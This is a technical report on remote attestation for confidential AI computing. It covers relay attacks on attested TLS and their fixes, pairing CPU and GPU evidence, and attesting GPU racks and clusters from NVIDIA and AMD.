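Suppose our company receives a CPU quote and a GPU report, and both pass every check. It still doesn't know whether the machine that produced them is the one at the other end of its network connection, or whether the GPU in the report belongs to the server in the quote. A signature stays valid no matter who delivers it, so an attacker can present genuine evidence from a good machine while the company's data goes somewhere else. A nonce doesn't prevent this *relay* attack, because it only shows when a machine signed the evidence. The evidence also needs *binding*, which means it has to contain something that ties it to one connection or one pair of devices.

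### What attested TLS puts in the quote

Most internet services protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). A TLS server uses a certificate to prove that it owns a name, such as a web address. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, points out that the certificate gives no assurance about the software and hardware behind the name. *Attested TLS* provides this assurance by adding evidence from a TEE to the connection.

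The current version, TLS 1.3, opens a connection with a *handshake*. Here g is a public value, and nobody can in practice recover x from g^x:

1. The client picks a secret x and sends g^x.
2. The server picks a secret y and sends g^y. Both sides can now compute g^xy, which an eavesdropper can't.
3. The server signs a record of the handshake with the private key that matches its certificate.
4. Both sides derive encryption keys from g^xy and the record of the handshake, and start to exchange data.

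Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties compute on confidential data together, added evidence to the third step. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how their system did this. The client sends a nonce with its opening message. The confidential VM generates a new signing key pair for the connection and requests a report from the AMD or Intel hardware with this value in the free field:

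SHA3-512(public key || nonce)

The 64-byte hash fills the field exactly. The VM puts the report in its certificate, and the client recomputes the hash and checks the report before sending any data.

A passing check shows that approved software in a genuine TEE recently chose this public key. The hash includes neither y nor g^xy, so only the signature in step 3 links the report to the connection, and anyone with a copy of the private key can make that signature. Miladinovic and colleagues accept that the security of their design "reduces entirely" to the assumption that this key never leaves the TEE.

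### Seven ways of binding, and none that prevents relay

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors tested this kind of design with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. It treats the cryptography as unbreakable and gives the attacker full control of the network. The property they wanted can be written as

client accepts evidence E with secret a, and server issues E with secret b ⟹ a = b

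If this holds, the client and the machine that produced the evidence share the same secret, so nobody can be sitting between them. The researchers tested three versions of the property, each with a different secret:

| Level | Secret that both ends must share |
|---|---|
| 1 | g^xy |
| 2 | The client's key for encrypting the rest of the handshake |
| 3 | The client's key for encrypting application data |

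Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. Our company needs level 3, since its secrets travel as application data.

They then tried seven values for the free field. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a draft submitted to the IETF and revised in September, list the values and the systems that use them:

| Value in the free field | Weakness | Used by |
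|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Anyone can pass it on | – |
| A separate attestation nonce | Anyone can pass it on | – |
| The "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | Fixed before the server replies | – |
| The server's public key | Fails if the private key leaks | – |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Contains no secret shared with the server | – |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Fails if the private key leaks | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta, a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
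| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Fails if the private key leaks | An older IETF draft |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The model covers handshakes in which only the server proves its identity. For the values that include the public key, it assumes the attacker has the matching private key.

The July slides *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) listed Meta's system under the TLS nonce alone, where relay doesn't require a stolen key. The September draft moves it to the sixth row of the table, based on Meta's updated specification. An attacker would now need the private key as well, but the draft still counts Meta and Contrast as vulnerable. Meta revised its white paper again in October, so this entry may already be out of date. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the Trail of Bits audit of Meta's system did not find the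 relay problem, and that the auditors did not use formal methods.

#### What the CVE covers

The vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697* covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. It rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and describes an attacker who has extracted the private key used in the handshake. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also applied the CVE number to Meta's and Edgeless Systems' products, which the formal analysis covers but the CVE record does not.

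An attacker who can read all of a VM's memory doesn't need a relay to get the model's weights, because they are in that memory too. The flaw adds most where an attacker can get the key and little else. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a threat database, states that getting the key takes physical access or an advanced attack such as a side channel. Sardar and colleagues argue that there are easier routes: a bug could leak a few bytes of memory, somebody could supply the key from outside the TEE, or the key could be predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poorly random numbers while signalling success, and software that built a key from them might produce one that an attacker could guess. According to the draft, though, nobody has shown this against a particular attested TLS product.

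The draft also counts published security advisories, 14 of them by September, as evidence against attesting during the handshake, but they are much weaker evidence than the ProVerif result. Three entries record the same Cocos AI flaw in different databases. The entry with the highest score concerns Contrast policies that failed to detect some substituted images. Judging by its title, this is a fault in checking software rather than in binding. Another, rated 9.1, concerns a Cocos AI verifier that could accept AMD evidence with an empty free field. This is a serious programming error, but a correct verifier for the same protocol would reject such evidence. The draft compares these scores with the lower ones for attacks on TEE hardware and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because two of the best-known hardware attacks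 on the draft's list have no score.

### A genuine machine in the wrong hands

Contrast had another flaw that attackers could exploit without a key from the customer's own server. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected firmware and software, regardless of which machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept the traffic and had broken into any TEE machine in their physical possession could therefore impersonate the customer's server.

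Better binding to the connection wouldn't fix this, because the verifier has no record of which machine it should be talking to. It needs a list of acceptable chips, which it could check against the chip identifier in AMD's report. Sardar and colleagues note that the IETF discussions left open how a customer would get the legitimate identifiers. The obvious source is the cloud provider, which our company is trying not to trust. A list from the provider would still help against outsiders, but it wouldn't help if a key leaked from a machine on the list.

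### Attesting after the handshake

The July slides describe the core problem as binding evidence to a server that the client hasn't authenticated yet. The key for application data depends on the whole handshake up to the server's last message, so evidence sent during the handshake comes too early to include that key. Sardar and colleagues think such evidence can reach level 2 at most.

If the VM waits until the handshake has finished, it can use a TLS *exporter*, a function that derives the same value at both ends from the connection's secrets. The VM puts a hash of this value into the free field and sends the evidence over the encrypted connection, and the client compares the hash with its own. An attacker in the middle has a separate connection to each side, with different secrets, so the hashes don't match even if the attacker has the certificate's private key.

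Attesting after the handshake takes an extra exchange of messages, and the client's software has to hold back its data until the check passes. But either side can ask for new evidence later on the same connection. Sardar and colleagues' main practical argument is that long connections need repeated attestation anyway, so attesting during the handshake as well only adds complexity.

Session binding is less convenient for large services because each connection requires a new report. With a key-based design, a server can reuse one report for many connections as long as it keeps the key. Flashbots, which develops infrastructure for Ethereum, had moved from Edgeless Systems' protocol to exporter values for the security benefit. *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* explains why Flashbots' engineers found session binding a poor fit for large systems where delay matters.

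#### A case for attesting during the handshake

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, defend a form of attestation during the handshake. Their system, TLSLatch, puts a hash of g^y into the free field. An attacker who has the certificate's private key can still sign a handshake, but would have to use a different y, so the evidence wouldn't match. A small program on the client's machine lets the opening message through and holds back everything after it until the evidence passes. Applications and certificates need no changes. On a server with processors from Hygon, a Chinese brand with its own confidential VMs, 1 KB requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an existing tool that wraps the whole TLS connection in an attested tunnel.

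This appears to contradict Sardar and colleagues, who hold that evidence without a shared secret can't prevent relay. They disagree because they make different assumptions about which key the attacker has. Gu, Chen and colleagues assume that y stays inside the TEE. This seems fair, because y is used for only one connection and anyone who had it could decrypt that connection regardless of the binding. But their security argument is a written proof, and nobody appears to have checked the design with ProVerif yet. The argument relies on the program in the VM correctly identifying which local connection produced g^y, and it requires customers to turn off TLS session resumption.

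#### Sending a secret instead

In August, the vendor Anjuna replied to the press coverage with *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), which argues that the researchers broke one way of joining evidence to a connection, while the processors and their signed reports still work as designed. This is right, since the researchers' analysis assumes that the hardware is sound and shows that a client can receive a sound report and still be wrong about who it is talking to.

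Van Lare recommends attesting the TEE before any session, giving it a secret if it passes, and using that secret to set up the connection. Anjuna sells a product that works this way. Our company's key release is similar, since the broker encrypts the model key with the public key in the evidence. A relay gains nothing if it can't decrypt the reply. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also encrypts each request to a key that the evidence covers, inside the ordinary TLS connection.

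Van Lare's claim that this makes diversion impossible is too strong, though. The secret still has to reach the TEE, and if the private key that decrypts it leaks, an attacker can read it. An attacker who has broken into a genuine machine of their own could also pass the check unless the broker restricts which machines it accepts. Sending a secret is useful because it leaves fewer moments when a leaked key matters, but it relies on much the same assumptions as the protocols it would replace.

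#### Where the fixes stand

Vendors have responded at different speeds. Privasys, another confidential computing company, switched two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation in September 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's vulnerable project was archived in July, and the older IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* reports that version 0.9.0 uses an exporter value and reaches level 2.

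Attested TLS has no finished standard yet. The charter of the IETF's working group on it, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for formal analysis alongside the design work. It limits the group to TLS 1.3 and bars it from changing existing messages or the way TLS derives its keys. This probably rules out the fix that Sardar and colleagues proposed for attestation during the handshake, because Miladinovic and colleagues describe that fix as a change to the server's signed message.

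Two proposals compete for the group's support. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer et al., 2026) would attest during the handshake and add a later step for repeat checks. Sardar and colleagues object that the value it binds still contains no shared secret. *Application Layer Attestation* (Sardar et al., 2026) would attest only after the handshake, using an existing TLS feature for proving an identity on an open connection. By late October 2026, the group had adopted only the description of use cases, according to the IETF's list of documents. Both protocols were still individual drafts, and formal analysis of the second was unfinished, according to *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar). A company that builds on either now should expect to change its software later.

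### Pairing a CPU with its GPU

The same problem arises inside the server. CPU evidence identifies a confidential VM, and GPU evidence identifies a GPU in confidential mode, but neither signature covers the other device. A host could in principle combine a valid CPU quote from one server with a valid GPU report from another.

*Composite attestation* appraises the VM and its GPU together. With Intel Trust Authority, software in the VM sends a TDX quote and the GPU's evidence in one request and receives one signed token that combines Intel's result with NVIDIA's. The relying party can then apply a single policy, such as "release the key only if the VM's image is on the list and the GPU passes".

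The software uses the same nonce, or values derived from it, for both devices so that no one can combine a new quote with an old GPU report. This shows that both devices answered the same request, but not that they are in the same machine. The GPU signs any nonce it receives, so an attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU in another building. Nonces have the same weakness in attested TLS.

What connects the two devices today is the software in the VM:

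1. The CPU signs measurements that cover the VM's kernel, its NVIDIA driver and the program that collects the evidence.
2. The driver opens its encrypted session with a GPU and checks that the GPU holds a private key certified by NVIDIA.
3. The program obtains the GPU's report and confirms that it comes from the GPU in that session.
4. The program adds a hash of the report to the CPU evidence.

For the last step, the program could fill the free field with

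SHA-512(nonce || VM's public key || hash of GPU report)

and request the quote afterwards. On Intel hardware it could instead extend RTMR3 with the hash. The company recomputes the value and learns which GPU report the approved software saw when it requested the quote. Without this step, the company has to trust the measured program to have submitted the right report. A token that lists a passing CPU and a passing GPU doesn't show by itself that anyone did this check, so the company should find out what its verifier's client software puts into each field.

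The pairing is therefore only as trustworthy as the VM's measurements. If they leave out the driver, a malicious driver could use one GPU and submit another's report. Someone who steals a CPU's signing key, which TEE.fail showed is possible with physical access, can forge a quote that links the VM to any GPU. The GPU's signature doesn't prevent either attack because it doesn't identify a VM.

### Letting the CPU enforce the pairing

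Direct device assignment would move part of this job from the driver to the processor. It combines TDISP with link encryption, which the PCIe standard calls Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The steps are roughly these:

1. Trusted firmware on the CPU side, such as Intel's TDX module or AMD's Secure Processor, opens an SPDM session with the GPU.
2. The two agree on keys for the PCIe link. From then on, the hardware encrypts each packet and detects any that somebody has altered, replayed or reordered.
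3. The firmware has the GPU lock its configuration. If the host changes a locked setting afterwards, the GPU enters an error state and stops handling the VM's data.
4. The VM receives the GPU's certificates and measurements, along with a description of the locked configuration, and decides whether to accept the device.
5. If it accepts, the CPU lets the GPU read and write the VM's private memory.

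The CPU, which has no part in the pairing today, would then tie a particular device to a particular VM. Someone who swapped the GPU or tapped the connection after the VM accepted the GPU would not have the link keys. A remote company would still depend on measured software in the VM to reject a bad GPU and include the accepted one in the evidence.

Hardly any customer can use TDISP yet. The H100 machines on Azure and Google Cloud are a generation too old. Google's other confidential GPU machine has a Blackwell GPU but uses plain SEV, whereas AMD's TDISP support is built on SEV-SNP. Software support is also incomplete. For now, companies that rent these machines must rely on the measured driver for the pairing.

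## From one GPU to a rack and a cluster

A 500 GB model needs at least six GPUs with 94 GB of memory each, and a large training job can use thousands. The GPUs constantly exchange parts of the model and intermediate results, so our company also has to know who can read the connections between them. Since the H100, NVIDIA has enlarged the group of chips that it protects together:

| Protected unit | Encrypted | Attested | Left out |
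|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 per confidential VM | Traffic between VM and GPU | VM and GPU | Direct traffic between GPUs, which this mode doesn't support |
| Eight Hopper GPUs and four switches (Protected PCIe) | Traffic between VM and GPUs | VM, GPUs and switches | NVLink traffic, which is unencrypted |
| Up to eight Blackwell GPUs | Traffic between VM and GPUs, and NVLink | VM and GPUs | Other servers |
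| Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | Traffic among 36 CPUs, 72 GPUs and attached devices | CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers | Other racks, shared storage and the job scheduler |

### Eight GPUs in one server

By August 2025 a server could run several confidential VMs at once, each with its own GPU. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), GPUs in different VMs still couldn't exchange data directly. A model spread over six of these GPUs would have had to send all data between them through the six VMs.

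*Protected PCIe* mode gives a single confidential VM all eight Hopper GPUs in a server, along with the four switches that route NVLink traffic between them. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance, so model weights cross the switches in plaintext. Malicious switch firmware could copy them, which is why NVIDIA extended attestation to cover the switches as well as the GPUs. The verifier should also count the reports, because if it only checks that each one is valid, it will accept a set with one switch missing.

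People with physical access are harder to rule out. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, confidential mode is meant to stop basic physical attacks, such as taps on the PCIe or memory connections, but not sophisticated ones. In Protected PCIe mode, a customer has to assume that nobody can tap the NVLink wiring inside the server.

The mode also can't replace its encryption keys while it runs. The encryption uses a message count that must never repeat under the same key, so if the count runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the VM, start it again and repeat the attestation.

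Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink at close to full speed, but the software arrived after the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's white paper described a mode that supports up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted NVLink, while the release notes from the same month still limited each VM to one GPU. A customer later confirmed in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200 GPUs worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA now lists eight-GPU support for its B200 and B300 servers.

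The first general release of NVIDIA's software for confidential containers, in 2026, also supports several B200s in one VM. NVIDIA requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode, and a VM that uses more than one GPU must use all of them. A provider therefore can't give four GPUs to our company and rent the other four to someone else.

### What the Grace Blackwell racks support

NVIDIA also sells Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, the GB200 and GB300 NVL72, with its own Grace CPUs. Its statements about confidential computing on these racks are hard to reconcile. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a developer asked whether the small GB10 chip's lack of support extended to all Grace Blackwell chips and was told that it was specific to the GB10. But NVIDIA's comparison of its two CPUs lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported"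 for its successor, Vera.

Both statements could be true if the racks' GPUs have a confidential mode but their CPUs have no TEE. The racks then couldn't run confidential VMs like AMD's or Intel's, because the CPUs couldn't keep the hypervisor out of a VM's memory.

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA launched another approach, Confidential Bare Metal. The customer rents a whole machine and runs its operating system directly on it, so there is no provider hypervisor to protect against. Sina's news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) says NVIDIA extended its confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks at the same time. Google Cloud is extending its support to A4X Max, its machine type built on GB300 racks. The report mentions hardware isolation, cryptographic proof and access control, but doesn't explain how a CPU without a TEE contributes to the proof.

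Our company would need that explanation before sending its weights. Even without a hypervisor, it would have to consider the motherboard firmware, the remote management controller and anyone who can reach the CPU's memory. Measured boot can show which operating system started, but it doesn't encrypt memory. Until NVIDIA or a provider publishes the details, it would be safer to treat bare metal on Grace as offering a weaker guarantee than a confidential VM.

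### What Vera Rubin promised in January

Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first NVIDIA rack whose CPUs support confidential computing. VentureBeat, covering the January 2026 announcement, reported that the rack "encrypts every bus." The building block is a *superchip* of two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU. Two superchips make a compute tray, and 18 trays make a rack.

According to its technical description, NVIDIA combines TDISP with encryption of PCIe links, NVLink, and the direct CPU-to-GPU and CPU-to-CPU connections. The goal is a single TEE for the whole rack.

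According to the description, attestation lets customers check the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload against reference values from NVIDIA. This can't be right for a workload the customer wrote. NVIDIA can publish the correct hash of its own driver, but it can't know the correct hash of our company's training program, so the company would still have to supply that value.

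The description also lists encrypted NVLink and, separately, switches that do arithmetic. During training, GPUs often need to add up their results. A Vera Rubin switch can do part of this addition, which NVIDIA says can halve the traffic for such operations. With ordinary encryption, the switch must decrypt the numbers to add them. Either the customer has to trust the switch's firmware with the decrypted data, or the feature has to be off in confidential mode. A customer should find out which applies before deciding that the switches don't need attestation.

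Vera Rubin also requires more trust in one company. In a server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, two companies sign the evidence. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes the CPUs, GPUs, switches and network cards, and supplies their reference values.

### What customers can attest in December 2026

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reported in June that production of the racks was ramping up, with shipments due in the autumn. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Cognition, which makes a software-engineering agent, brought up the first customer cluster at the cloud company CoreWeave in early September.

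Confidential mode on those racks is harder to confirm. In May, Red Hat (2026) described confidential computing as available on Hopper and Blackwell "today, and Rubin in the future". NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists no Grace Blackwell or Rubin system among the supported platforms for version 1.0.0 of the container software. The October announcement added eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 CPUs, the type that AMD and Intel make, but Sina's report doesn't include Vera Rubin NVL72 among the additions. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page, claims rack-scale protection for Vera Rubin NVL72 and refers customers to a separate page for supported configurations.

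| Provider | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Vera Rubin NVL72 for rent; a supporter of NVIDIA confidential computing | Confidential mode and attestation on those racks |
| Google Cloud | Confidential support announced for GB300 racks | What evidence a customer receives from them |
| Microsoft Azure | Confidential VM with one H100; a supporter of NVIDIA confidential computing | Any confidential rack |
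| Nebius and Nscale | Supporters of NVIDIA confidential computing | Which machines and modes |

Our company can therefore rent a Vera Rubin rack, but none of these providers is confirmed to let a customer attest the whole rack. The largest unit with well-documented attestation support is still a server with eight Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. Some large customers may have private arrangements that go further.

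### Beyond the rack

A training job also uses equipment that isn't part of any single server. Some of this equipment needs attestation, but the customer can avoid trusting other parts of it.

**Traffic between servers.** Ordinary clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory without involving the CPU. The August 2025 release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. To reach a GPU in another server, data has to take a longer route:

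1. The first GPU encrypts the data and places it in the bounce buffer.
2. The first VM decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network.
3. The second VM decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU.
4. The second GPU decrypts it inside its protected memory.

The network handles only encrypted data, so it needs no attestation. But the two VMs have to attest each other when they set up their connection, or one of them might send the data to an impostor.

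A network card that reads GPU memory directly receives the data unencrypted, so it has to be part of the attested group. ConnectX-9, the card in Vera Rubin racks, has secure boot and device attestation, and can encrypt traffic with the IPsec and PSP protocols. A report on its firmware wouldn't show whether encryption is on for a particular job, or who chose the keys. If the provider chose them, it could read the traffic. The customer's measured software therefore has to set up the keys or check how the card got them.

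**Data processing units.** A DPU is a small computer, with its own processor and memory, that runs networking, storage and security services for a server. BlueField-4, the DPU in Vera Rubin racks, has a feature called ASTRA that isolates these services from customers' software. NVIDIA describes it as a trusted control point for the people who build and run the infrastructure. This isolation protects a provider from its customers, but our company is worried about the provider. It would want evidence about the DPU's software too, or encryption that the DPU can't undo.

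Most servers have a management controller, a second, smaller processor that lets technicians work on them remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it can give technicians a virtual screen and keyboard, control the power and update firmware. Confidential VMs and GPUs in confidential mode both prevent it from accessing customers' data. On bare metal, the host's operating system belongs to the customer, and a virtual keyboard or new firmware is a more direct way into that system. The controller isn't on NVIDIA's January list of components to attest.

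Attacks below the operating system are a concern for AI. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports a joint demonstration by NVIDIA and the security firm Eclypsium of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has an interest in the result.

**Storage.** The VM can encrypt files before they leave it and keep the keys, so the files stay secret even if the storage system is not attested. The storage system could still return an old copy of a file, as with an encrypted disk. Vera Rubin adds a shared flash layer for the *KV cache*, the intermediate results that a language model keeps while it processes a conversation. These results derive from users' prompts, so a confidential service would have to encrypt them before sending them to shared storage.

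The **job scheduler** decides which machines run which part of a job. It can delay a job or choose the wrong machines, but it doesn't need to see any secrets. If the key broker checks each machine itself, it won't give a key to a machine that the scheduler chose wrongly.

### Attesting a whole job

Neither NVIDIA's nor Intel's verification service has a documented way to check a training job as a whole, confirming that every machine in it passed attestation, runs the right program and communicates only with the other machines in the job.

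Two NVIDIA engineers addressed this in a June talk at the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit. The abstract by Nertney and Gilson (2026) mentions a "multi-node solution" for confidential computing, and describes attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system as a challenge. It names three problems that the industry still has to solve:

- *Inconsistent implementations.* If two devices follow the same standard differently, the verifier needs special code for each.
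- *Gaps in policy standards.* A company that wants to require, say, 18 trays with a minimum firmware version may have to write that rule again for every verifier.
- *Binding.* The verifier needs a way to tie the evidence from 72 GPUs to one rack, to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

The first two mostly create extra work. The third is more serious because it could let a verifier approve the wrong machines. Ordinary users also commonly have trouble with attestation. VentureBeat reported on a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents had difficulty validating it.

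A customer could build a job-level check from existing parts. The IETF architecture already has a similar idea, a lead attester that gathers evidence from the other parts of a composite device. For a training job, it could work like this:

1. The company writes a manifest with the approved software, the firmware versions and the number of machines.
2. It attests one confidential VM, the coordinator, and gives it the manifest.
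3. The coordinator attests every other machine and its GPUs. It gives each machine that passes a certificate for this job.
4. The machines accept connections only from others with such a certificate.
5. The coordinator signs a list of members and updates it whenever one joins or leaves.

The company then has to check only the coordinator and the signed list. But a bug in the coordinator could admit any number of bad machines, so its code needs at least as much review as the training program.

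#### Fleet and out-of-band attestation

Nertney and Gilson also describe extending attestation to "fleet intelligence" and to out-of-band checks. In the usual in-band method, the driver on the server or in the VM requests the report from the GPU. An out-of-band check reaches the device by another path, typically through the management controller. It can work before the operating system starts or after it has crashed, and an operator can run it without access to a customer's VM.

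An operator could use such checks to find counterfeit cards or outdated firmware among thousands of machines. They are less useful for our company. Device signatures make the reports hard to forge, but the provider controls the path the reports take and can leave machines out. A clean report on the whole fleet also doesn't show which of its GPUs received the model.

### A worked example with 40,000 GPUs

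According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold about 40,000 Rubin GPUs. At 72 to a rack, they fill about 556 racks, with 20,000 Vera CPUs in 10,000 trays. A company that wanted to train one model on all of them would have to check them all before releasing its data.

The amount of computing is modest. An H100 report has 64 measurement records, and if a Rubin report has the same number, the verifier makes

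40,000 × 64 = 2,560,000 comparisons.

At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 82 MB, which an ordinary computer can compare in seconds. Checking certificates takes more work. With five certificates per GPU, a simple verifier would send 200,000 revocation queries, but a verifier can reuse the answers for the upper certificates, which many GPUs share. The CPUs, switches and network cards add their own evidence.

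Failures are the harder part. Suppose each GPU independently passes with a probability of 0.999. This is an assumption for the example rather than a measured rate. The expected number of failures is

40,000 × 0.001 = 40,

and the chance that every GPU passes is

0.999^40,000 ≈ 4 × 10^-18.

A rule that all 40,000 must pass would in practice never let the job start. For even a 50% chance of a perfect result, the failure rate would have to fall to about one in 58,000. The company therefore needs a policy for partial failure, and its cost depends on how much equipment one failed GPU rules out:

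| What one failed GPU excludes | Average number excluded | GPUs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 40 GPUs | 40 |
| Its tray of four | 40 trays | 160 |
| Its rack of 72 | 39 racks | 2,780 |
| The whole job | 1 job | 40,000 |

A failure therefore affects more GPUs when the protected unit is larger. If the rack is a single TEE, one GPU with an unexplained measurement can cast doubt on the other 71. The company would want a way to remove a tray and attest the remaining trays as a smaller group.

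It also shouldn't confuse having enough machines with admitting bad ones. "Start when 99% have passed" is a sensible rule for deciding when the job can begin. But the machines that failed must not receive the key, because a single compromised one could leak whatever part of the model it handles. The policy can treat different causes differently:

- If the verifier got no answer, it tries again with a new nonce.
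- If a measurement doesn't match but the manufacturer has documented a harmless cause, someone at the company can approve that exact value.
- If a measurement doesn't match for an unknown reason, the tray stays out until somebody has investigated it.
- If a signature is wrong or a certificate is revoked, the tray stays out and the company treats the failure as a possible attack.

If forty machines fail attestation every time a job starts, one real attack could go unnoticed among them. The operator therefore has to record why each machine failed, even when the job has enough machines to run without the failed ones.

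Real failures also aren't independent. One wrong reference value could make every GPU with the same firmware fail attestation, and an outage at the verifier could stop all 40,000. The figure of 40 covers only scattered faults, so the company needs a separate plan for failures that affect much of the data centre at once.

### When the hardware changes

A job that runs for weeks won't finish on exactly the machines it started with. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin for fast repairs. Technicians can replace trays while the rest of the rack keeps working, and assembling a tray takes about five minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half for Blackwell. According to the driver notes for NVIDIA's current racks, one switch tray can already fail or be removed while the GPUs continue at reduced bandwidth.

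After a compute tray is replaced, the old attestation result describes hardware that is no longer there. The new tray has four GPUs and two CPUs with different identities and keys. The coordinator has to attest them before they join, and if the company keeps a list of acceptable chips, somebody must add the new ones. The job should also change its shared keys when a tray is removed, so that the old tray can't read later traffic.

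Rubin GPUs can repair some of their on-chip memory in the field. If a repair changes a measured setting, a genuine GPU could start failing the comparison with reference values, as repaired Hopper GPUs did with older drivers.

### Updating 556 racks

A data centre can't update all its firmware at once without stopping all its work. At 20 racks a day, updating 556 racks takes four weeks, and the verifier has to accept both old and new versions during that time. If the old version has a serious security hole, the company must choose between accepting vulnerable machines for up to four weeks and rejecting them, which would remove most of its capacity on the first day.

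The parts of a rack have separate versions too. The release notes for NVIDIA's GB300 rack list the GPU driver, network software and firmware tools individually, alongside bundles of tray firmware. Three components that each have an old and a new version can be combined in eight ways, and the operator may have tested only two of them. A verifier that compares each component with its own manifest will pass all eight. To prevent this, the company's policy has to list approved combinations as well as approved versions. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations for its GPUs, with the status of their reference values.

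Some updates are also one-way. For example, NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading a Hopper server from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. This makes rollback attacks harder, but an operator who finds a fault in the new version has to wait for a fix. Updating and attesting a few racks first is an easy way to check whether the new reference values are right.

Vera Rubin's NVLink switches can take software updates without stopping the job. After an update, evidence from the start of the job describes software that the switch no longer runs, so the verifier needs to know about each update and request new evidence. Orchestration software also changes often. NVIDIA (2026) calls configuring Kubernetes for hardware such as Vera Rubin complex and error-prone, because drivers, kernels, networking and schedulers all have to work together. If the measurements cover one of these components, a fix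 to it also needs a new reference value.

### Restarting the job

Training programs regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model that they can resume from after a crash. If a fault stops the whole job, all 40,000 GPUs may need attestation again before they can decrypt the last checkpoint. To finish in ten minutes, the verifier has to handle 67 GPUs a second, as well as the CPUs. If the verifier depends on a service that is down, the entire data centre sits idle.

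NVIDIA says Vera Rubin will support live checks, cached results, and sites with no outside connection. Caching reference values and recent revocation responses is fairly safe if they expire soon. Reusing an old verdict is riskier, because the machine may have restarted with different software since then. A local verifier with cached reference values can still request new evidence from every machine during an outage.

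Small mistakes can also force restarts. NVIDIA warns in an operations guide that if somebody clears a GPU's ready state after attestation, its driver won't load again until the whole VM is reset. In a job that needs all its machines at every step, one such reset can leave thousands of GPUs idle, so the operator needs attested spare trays.

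## Other accelerators, and GPUs without vendor attestation

NVIDIA's attestation works because NVIDIA puts a key in each chip, publishes reference values and runs a service that checks the evidence. But much AI work runs on chips from AMD, Google, Amazon or Huawei, on older NVIDIA GPUs, or on consumer cards rented through online marketplaces. Before using any of these, our company would want to know whether the chip has a hardware identity, whether it signs measurements, who can verify them, and whether a customer can get all this today.

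### AMD's Instinct GPUs

According to AMD's documents, the answer to the first two questions is yes, but they give few details. For the MI350 series, released in 2025, AMD lists secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". Since DICE derives a key from the firmware, a verifier should be able to distinguish a genuine GPU with approved firmware from anything else. But the datasheet doesn't mention a TEE. Without one, the host could read the model's weights from the GPU's memory even if the GPU can prove which firmware it runs.

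AMD launched the next chip, the MI455X, on 23 July 2026. In its white paper on the design, AMD describes a root of trust in the silicon, a TEE, and support for SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's driver also uses to open a session with a GPU. A product brief from AMD (2026) adds DICE identity for each device, memory encryption and "runtime attestation". AMD doesn't define the last term, which could mean measuring software as it loads or, much less usefully, only resending the start-up measurements on request.

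The TEE includes AMD's Trusted I/O, which lets a confidential VM admit a device into its protected environment. According to AMD, the VM can securely retrieve the device's identity and configuration before accepting or rejecting it. Our company's measured software could therefore check the GPU without relying on the cloud provider's assessment.

It would still need something to compare the evidence with. The white paper describes neither a verification service nor reference values like those in NVIDIA's RIM files. AMD may supply them privately to large customers. Without them, a customer could perhaps confirm that the chip is genuine, but couldn't tell good firmware from bad.

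AMD also sells the MI455X as part of Helios, a rack design with 72 GPUs and 18 AMD CPUs. The GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them, but this is optional, so the attestation evidence would have to show whether encryption is on. If the data is encrypted from one GPU to another, the rack's 12 switches never handle it unencrypted, and the customer doesn't have to trust them.

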